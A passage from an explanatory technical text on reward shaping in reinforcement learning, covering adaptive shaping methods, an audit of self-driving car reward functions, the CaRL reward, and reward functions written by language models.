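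Bahrpeyma describes several corrections by Forbes and others. One subtracts every bonus by the end of the episode, adjusting for discounting, so that the bonus affects when the agent receives reward but not the total. *ELLA* uses a similar correction for simple instructions. This kind of correction works less well in long episodes, where the subtraction may come thousands of steps after the bonus.

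A later correction intervenes only when the bonus would make a worse action look better than the best one. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must explore for a long time before scoring, this correction kept the benefit of the bonus, while the earlier corrections did no better than training without one. But the method relies on the agent's own estimates of return to identify worse actions, and its guarantee assumes that training eventually settles on a stable policy.

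### Learning how much to trust a shaping reward

Hu and colleagues accept that a shaping reward may be partly wrong, and let training determine how much of it to use. They multiply the shaping reward f by a weight z, which can be different for every state and action:

r̃ = r + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

Training alternates between improving the policy under the combined reward r̃ and adjusting the weights to improve that policy's return under the original reward r alone.

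To adjust the weights, the method must calculate how they affect the policy. Suppose increasing one weight by 0.1 would raise the probability of braking from 50% to 51%, and the original reward is 2 lower for braking than for not braking. The increase would then lower the expected return by 0.02, so the method reduces the weight. A weight can also fall below zero, which turns a penalty into a reward.

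The change from 50% to 51% is hard to estimate because the policy depends on the weights only through training. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, so the effect of changing them can be calculated directly. The second follows the effect of the weights through the latest round of training. The third also carries forward their effects from earlier rounds, which is more accurate but takes more computation.

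They tested the method on pole balancing and simulated robots, and also gave it some deliberately harmful shaping rewards. The method used the helpful rewards and learned to ignore the harmful ones, and in some tests it turned harmful rewards into useful ones. Unlike with potential-based shaping, there is no proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged. It relies on measurements of the original return, which are noisy because reinforcement learning results vary so much from run to run.

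The method would be counterproductive for the gap problem if the designers treated fuel consumption as the original reward and the gap penalty as the shaping reward. The penalty makes the car give up some fuel savings, so training would tend to reduce the penalty's weight to zero or below. That adjustment would be correct for the original reward, but the car would go back to leaving large gaps. To prevent this, the designers would have to include the gap penalty in the original reward, where the method cannot change its weight.

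### The guarantees as of August 2026

Bahrpeyma classified 21 methods that add a shaping reward and revise it during training. Six are proven to preserve the best policy exactly, and all six adjust the shaping reward using the agent's own experience. Another six adjust it according to how well the agent performs on the original task, as Hu and colleagues do, but none of these has such a proof.

The theory does not rule out a method with both properties. Bahrpeyma suggests letting any source of information, including the agent's performance, determine the potential, while keeping the potential-based formula fixed. Müller and Kudenko have proposed a method of this kind, which learns the potential from a vision-language model's preferences between stretches of the agent's behaviour. Bahrpeyma does not count it among the six, because its updates recalculate stored rewards and the proof may not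 cover that.

The counts cover papers that one researcher selected by following citations, not the whole field. The proofs concern the mathematical task rather than the training software, so a method with a correct proof can still lose its guarantee if the potential is not zero at the end of an episode or if stored experiences mix old and new potentials.

For this reason, Bahrpeyma recommends testing a changing shaping reward against three alternatives: no shaping, the best fixed potential, and the same method with its adjustments switched off. Designers should also test it with deliberately misleading guidance, the kind of test that exposed the error in dynamic potential-based advice. In every case, they should measure performance on the original reward throughout training. For a highway controller, these tests would show whether shaping helps the car save fuel, but they would reveal an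 excessive gap only if the original reward depended on the gap or designers measured it separately.

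## Reward functions for self-driving cars, audited and simplified

Potential-based shaping protects an objective that designers have already written down. Researchers who train self-driving cars usually write one reward that mixes what they want with hints about how to achieve it, so there is no separate objective to protect. Knox and colleagues audited 19 papers on this kind of training. They could calculate total scores for nine of the rewards, and under seven of them a car earned more by crashing halfway to its destination than by staying parked.

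### How the audit worked

Knox and colleagues looked for every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving at leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals. They found 13 and added six from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They chose ten of the 19 arbitrarily for closer study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end an episode. Knox and colleagues asked the researchers who wrote the other nine for the missing details.

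The table lists their eight checks and how many rewards or papers failed each.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19, and 2 arguable cases |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse drive earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
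| Loopholes | Trained cars show an unwanted habit that increases their reward | 1 mild case |
| Missing aims | The reward ignores an outcome that people care about | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward to improve the trained car's behaviour | 8 of 8 that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the task | 9 of 10 |

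A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a reason to look more closely. The count for shaping depends on judgement, because someone has to decide whether a term measures an outcome or a way of achieving it. The count for risk tolerance includes a reward for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world safety standards.

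### Hints mixed into the objective

Some of the audited rewards encourage cars to stay near the centre of the lane, pass other vehicles or steer straight, and others penalise lane changes. The behaviour these rewards encourage often accompanies good driving, but penalising lane changes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

In an appendix to the first version of their audit, Knox and colleagues describe a 2020 reward function by Wang and others that adds 0.02 for each metre between the car and the nearest vehicle ahead or behind, up to 20 metres. A car 10 metres away gets 0.2 at each step of its planned movement, and a car 20 metres or more away gets 0.4. Because the bonus stops growing at 20 metres, it gives the car no reason to drop back further or to close a longer gap.

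The agent also chooses its own desired speed, and the main speed term penalises only departures from that speed. A car that chooses a low speed therefore loses little from this term and collects the distance bonus for longer. A reward of 100 for reaching the destination and a penalty of 50 for running out of time both discourage driving slowly. The audit does not report whether the trained cars did so anyway.

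Reward terms that measure real aims can conflict too. A reward for saving fuel discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that this conflict does no harm if the terms are weighted correctly, because the car will use more fuel whenever safety matters more. But a car that gives up safety to stay in the centre of its lane gains something nobody wanted for its own sake. The gap penalty on Interstate 24, by contrast, represented a real disadvantage to other drivers.

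Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none listed the shaping terms separately from the objective or discussed whether shaping changed the best policy. Only three of the eight reported the trained cars' return. For the other five, a reader cannot easily tell whether a car that crashed often was maximising a bad reward or had trained poorly.

The one loophole came from a racing game, in which Jaritz and others subtracted reward according to the car's distance from the middle of the track. They reported that the cars stayed in the middle instead of taking the best racing line. Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes, perhaps because designers had kept adjusting their rewards until such behaviour disappeared.

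### A crash that earns more than parking

Knox and colleagues calculated the return for three imaginary cases, in which the car reaches its destination, drives well until it crashes halfway there, or stays parked. They ignored discounting, and where a paper did not give the route length or the car's speed, they made assumptions that favoured the car.

Their example from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how a crash can come out ahead of parking. The researchers who released CARLA in 2017 trained a car with a reward that adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for moving completely into the other lane. On a one-kilometre route, a car that accelerates to 60 kilometres per hour and crashes halfway earns

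500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 = 501

A parked car earns no reward. The collision directly changes the return very little. The car that crashes mainly loses the reward for the remaining 500 metres, which the parked car doesn't earn either.

Another weakness of the lane term is that it depends on the change in how far the car overlaps the other lane, so a car that crosses over loses 2, loses nothing more while it stays there, and gets the 2 back when it returns. A potential-based gap penalty has the same property.

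### The crash rate at which driving stops paying

Under the two remaining rewards, a parked car does earn more than a car that is certain to crash. Knox and colleagues then asked how likely a crash has to be before parking becomes the better choice. If p is the probability of arriving safely, driving and parking earn the same when

return for parking = p × (return for arriving) + (1 − p) × (return for crashing)

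One of these two rewards comes from a 2018 study by Isele and others of cars crossing intersections. The car loses 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 if it crashes and gains 1 if it gets across. Knox and colleagues assume that crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that a parked car waits until the time limit of 20 seconds, or 100 steps. The returns are

arriving: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

crashing halfway: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1

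parking: −1

The equation gives p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9 = 0.835. The car earns more reward by driving if it crashes in fewer than 16.5% of attempts, or about one in six.

Dividing 0.835 by 0.165 gives about 5.06 successful crossings for every crash. The crossing that ends in the crash counts as half, which brings the total to 5.56. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car travels 5.56 × 20 metres, or 0.11 kilometres, per crash.

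For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel between crashes when they are legally drunk. They multiplied that age group's crash rate by 37, an estimate of the extra risk from alcohol. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than these drunk drivers.

The strictest reward, from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, makes driving worthwhile above 1.02 kilometres per crash. A car at that limit would crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, which implies that the teenager travels about 2,000 kilometres per crash. This human estimate is rough, since the first version of the audit gave a ratio of 4,666, but a correction of that size would not change the conclusion.

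The published calculation for LeTS-Drive also misstates the return for crashing as −515.71, because it omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The full formula gives about −2,342, and the published distance of 1.02 kilometres follows from that figure.

Comparing distances is somewhat unfair to a car that only crosses intersections, because 20 metres of intersection are more dangerous than 20 metres of ordinary road. Still, few people would accept a crash in one of every six crossings, or in one of every 26 LeTS-Drive trips.

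The tolerated risk also depends on the time limit, which designers may choose for convenience. Isele and others allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the car's view was blocked. If crossing still takes 4 seconds, the return for parking falls to −3, and driving has the higher expected return even if 35% of attempts end in a crash.

To bring the crash rate allowed by the intersection reward down to the drunk teenager's, the designers would have to raise the crash penalty from 10 to about 180,000. An untrained car crashes often, so with such a penalty it might learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive reasonably well. Alternatively, designers could keep the strict penalty in the true reward and soften it early in training with a shaping reward that fades to zero as the car improves.

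### Adjusting the reward until the car behaves

In trial-and-error reward design, a designer trains a car, watches how it drives, changes the reward and trains it again until the behaviour looks right. The designers of eight audited rewards described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all had worked this way, starting with a weighted sum of terms and then changing the weights or the terms.

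Designers risk fitting the reward to one training method. Suppose a car hesitates at junctions because its algorithm explores too little, and the designers respond by raising the bonus for speed. The car stops hesitating, but a better algorithm might have solved the problem with the original bonus, and might learn to drive too fast with the higher one. If the designers later use this reward to compare algorithms, they will also favour the one they used for tuning.

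Knox and colleagues suspect that designers test many rewards in short training runs and then train for longer with the one they choose. The longer run gives the agent more opportunity to find a loophole that did not appear in the short runs.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. Designers may tune a separate shaping reward freely, because it is part of the training method and not the task. They may also change the true reward if a car's behaviour shows them that they left out something they care about. The Interstate 24 designers did roughly this when they added a penalty on gaps after seeing their controller keep the maximum permitted distance. Choosing that reward's coefficients by comparing trained controllers is closer to the practice that Knox and colleagues criticise.

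Another way to choose weights is to express every outcome in money. Knox and colleagues point out that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A one-in-a-million risk of death would count as a loss of $11.60. Fuel already has a price, and designers could price the time other drivers lose behind a slow car. The weights would then come from outside the training process, although people could still disagree about the prices.

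### A reward with one main term

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, take a different approach and remove most of the terms. They train cars mainly in CARLA and give them exact information about the road and other vehicles, so their experiments test decisions and not vision. The reward at each step is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each p is a penalty factor for one rule, such as the speed limit. It equals 1 while the car obeys the rule and less than 1 while it breaks the rule. A serious violation, such as a collision, ends the episode. T is 1 if the episode ends with a collision or a red-light violation, and 0 otherwise.

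On a one-kilometre route, for example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 0.1% of the route in a tenth of a second and earns 0.1. If it is speeding and the penalty factor is 0.5, it earns 0.05. A perfect drive earns 100 in total, and no car can earn more by waiting or driving in loops.

### How added terms can trap training

Many earlier rewards for CARLA follow a design that Toromanoff and others published in 2020. Hand-written rules calculate the speed, position and direction the car should have, and the reward is

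speed score − 0.5 × position error − 0.5 × direction error

The speed score is 1 at the desired speed and drops by 1/40 for each kilometre per hour of difference. The position error rises to 1 at 2 metres from the ideal path. On a straight road, the direction error reaches 1 at 10 degrees.

Suppose the desired speed is 40 kilometres per hour. A car standing still in the right position scores 0. A beginner driving at 20 kilometres per hour, 1.5 metres off the path and pointing 10 degrees the wrong way, scores

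0.5 − 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.375

Perfect driving scores 1, so the reward ranks the policies correctly. But the beginner scores lower than the stationary car, so a method that improves the policy in small steps may teach the car to stop. Toromanoff and others also ended an episode when a car stopped for no reason, which makes stopping less attractive.

Under the reward in *CaRL*, the same beginner earns a little for each metre of progress, and a stationary car earns nothing. Penalties multiply this reward by a factor that can reduce it but cannot make it negative. The factors for rules that a beginner cannot avoid breaking, such as limits on uncomfortable acceleration, must stay above zero, or the beginner would earn nothing by moving.

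Jaeger and colleagues tested both approaches using Roach, an earlier system with a reward similar to Toromanoff's. They varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps each policy update uses. The table shows driving scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of the route completed with deductions for violations. Each score is an average over five training runs, followed by the standard deviation.

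| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, with several added terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| *CaRL*, with one main term | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With larger mini-batches, the car trained on the Roach reward did not drive at all on many routes, which kept its position and direction scores high. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches make adjustments to the policy less random, so training is less likely to escape a poor policy by chance. If both runs used the same amount of driving, the larger batch also meant fewer adjustments, so slow learning may explain part of the failure. When training ended, the car was starting to accelerate but could not yet steer.

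The Roach reward worked better than the simple one with small batches but almost completely failed with larger ones on the same task. This shows how closely a reward can fit one training setup. Toromanoff and others were among the designers who told Knox and colleagues that they had tuned their reward by trial and error.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that cars trained on the Roach reward sometimes waited at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car stopped there gets the full speed score. If a light is red for 40 seconds and green for 10, a car that never moves gets the full speed score 80% of the time, with no risk of steering badly or crashing. Many cars eventually learned to drive on, but they still slowed down near green lights, presumably to catch the next red. Because this habit persisted, the paper's results suggest that the reward itself is partly to blame,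 and not only the training.

### Benchmark scores

The simple reward in *CaRL* allowed the car to train on much more data using large batches. Increasing training from 10 million to 300 million steps, with a mini-batch of 16,384, raised the driving score from 31 to 64. The longer training took a week on a machine with eight GPUs.

The table compares the result with other systems on 36 CARLA routes, each one to two kilometres long with 5 to 21 dangerous situations.

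| System | Method | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| *CaRL* | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% |

The 42-point lead over Roach reflects differences in training data and settings as well as in the reward. Roach trained on a thirtieth as much data, and better training settings alone raised its score from 22 to 33. At the smaller scale, with the better batch size for each, the two rewards scored 34 and 38, only 4 points apart. The simple reward helped mainly by allowing the larger training run.

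PDM-Lite still scored highest, helped by information about each dangerous situation that no real car would have. It also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 kilometres per hour against 16.4 for *CaRL*, which may have helped it avoid collisions.

Jaeger and colleagues also tested their method on nuPlan, a simulator that uses recordings of real traffic. *CaRL* scored 91.3 out of 100 when other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the car. The best purely learned competitor, Diffusion Planner, scored 89.6 and 82.7. A system of hand-written rules again did best, with 92.8 and 92.1.

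nuPlan required a second source of reward. Each simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and a finished car would otherwise have no reason to avoid a collision. The car therefore also receives a constant bonus at every step. In the merge experiments, a reward at every step had encouraged cars to stay on the road longer, but in nuPlan the car cannot extend the run beyond 15 seconds.

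### Checking the simple reward

The *CaRL* reward fails one of the checks in the audit. A car that crashes halfway along its route earns 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car earns nothing. Without discounting, any crash after the first 1% of the route scores better than never setting off. Jaeger and colleagues keep the crash penalty small so that a policy that is still learning does not lose reward by starting to drive. Knox and colleagues had tried to answer this argument for leniency with temporary shaping.

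The loss from a crash also shrinks as the car approaches its destination. A crash subtracts 1 point and forfeits the reward for the rest of the route, which is 50 points at the halfway mark but only 1 point when 1% of the route is left.

Measuring progress as a percentage causes another problem, which Knox and colleagues described before *CaRL* appeared. A car that always stops halfway averages 50%, and so does a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they begin. Most passengers would prefer the second car, but both earn the same average reward for progress.

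The reward also has no term for following distance. A car that falls 200 metres behind the one in front still earns 100 if it finishes the route, and only discounting gives it an incentive to arrive sooner. A long gap lowers the risk of a collision that would end the episode. Jaeger and colleagues did not study high-speed highway driving, so their results do not show what gaps a car would keep there.

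A reward can also be too simple. Jaeger and colleagues describe a reward by Lu and others that only penalises collisions and leaving the road. If other drivers reacted to the car, never moving would be the best policy under this reward. The car learned to drive because Lu and others also trained it to imitate people, and because the other vehicles in their simulator replayed recorded movements and would hit a stationary car.

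### A successful reward with many terms

GIGAFLOW, a 2025 system by Cusumano-Towner and others, shows that training can succeed with several reward terms. As Jaeger and colleagues describe it, the simulated cars learn by driving among other cars that use the same policy. Training varies the weights of the reward terms at random and gives them to the policy as input. The policy learns many driving styles this way, and the designers choose among them afterwards by setting the weights.

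In nuPlan's reactive traffic, GIGAFLOW scored 93.8, slightly above the best *CaRL* model's 93.1. It needed a trillion training samples, compared with a billion for *CaRL*, but its total is inflated because each car in a simulation counts as a separate source of samples. Its simulator was also so fast that the total computing effort was similar.

A reward function with several terms therefore does not have to limit how well a car drives. The designers still have to find good weights, but they can test a new set without retraining the car. For a controller that leaves long gaps, they could raise the weight on following distance and check the effect on fuel and throughput within a few test drives, if training had covered that weight.

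### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions as code from a description of the task. This saves work for designers, but the code can contain the same mistakes that designers make. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on nine small grid worlds and four simulated robot tasks. In one grid world, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

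Claude Haiku 4.5, the model used for most tests, repeatedly made two kinds of mistake. One was *reward flooding*, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One DoorKey function added 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, completing the task only about 5% of the time. The other was to get the simulator wrong, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the added rewards were too small to help.

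Wang and colleagues tried to repair these functions automatically. An agent first trains for 500 episodes with the new reward. If its average reward is above 0.5 but it succeeds in fewer than 20% of episodes, the program warns the language model about possible flooding. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, the program warns that the added rewards may be too weak. The model then revises the reward code up to three times before the full training of 3,000 episodes.

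The table gives success rates for five of the grid worlds, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | No added reward | Model's first attempt | After repair | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8 × 8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

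On DoorKey, success depended almost entirely on which reward function the model wrote. The success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across different functions, but only 0.3 points across repeated training runs with the same function. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no added reward.

Extra training does not explain the improvement on DoorKey and KeyCorridor. Agents trained on the first reward function for as many episodes as the whole repair process used reached 57.9% and 54.8%. The wording of the instructions mattered more. When the model saw only the average reward and success rate, its revised functions reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%, even without a diagnosis of the particular function.

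Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, in which the model received the list and a full description of the simulator before its first attempt. They tested Haiku 4.5 and two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the same two tasks. Repair raised the average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Opus 5 showed the largest gain, from 84.2% to 99.9% on KeyCorridor, but this came from only four of its ten runs. With the fuller instructions, the models also stopped misreading the simulator. Much of the original benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model in advance what tends to go wrong.

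The diagnosis can also do harm. In a test with only three runs, removing the warning about flooding raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, perhaps because the warning had led the model to change rewards that were already working. In two tasks where simulated robots learn to run or hop, the program recorded a success rate of zero because those tasks have no point at which the robot succeeds. Since rewards were high while recorded success was zero, the program reported flooding every time, and the model removed useful terms. Replacing the rule with one that tracks whether returns are rising stopped the false warnings but did not reliably improve performance.

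Wang and colleagues did not test driving, but a highway controller has no definite point of success either.
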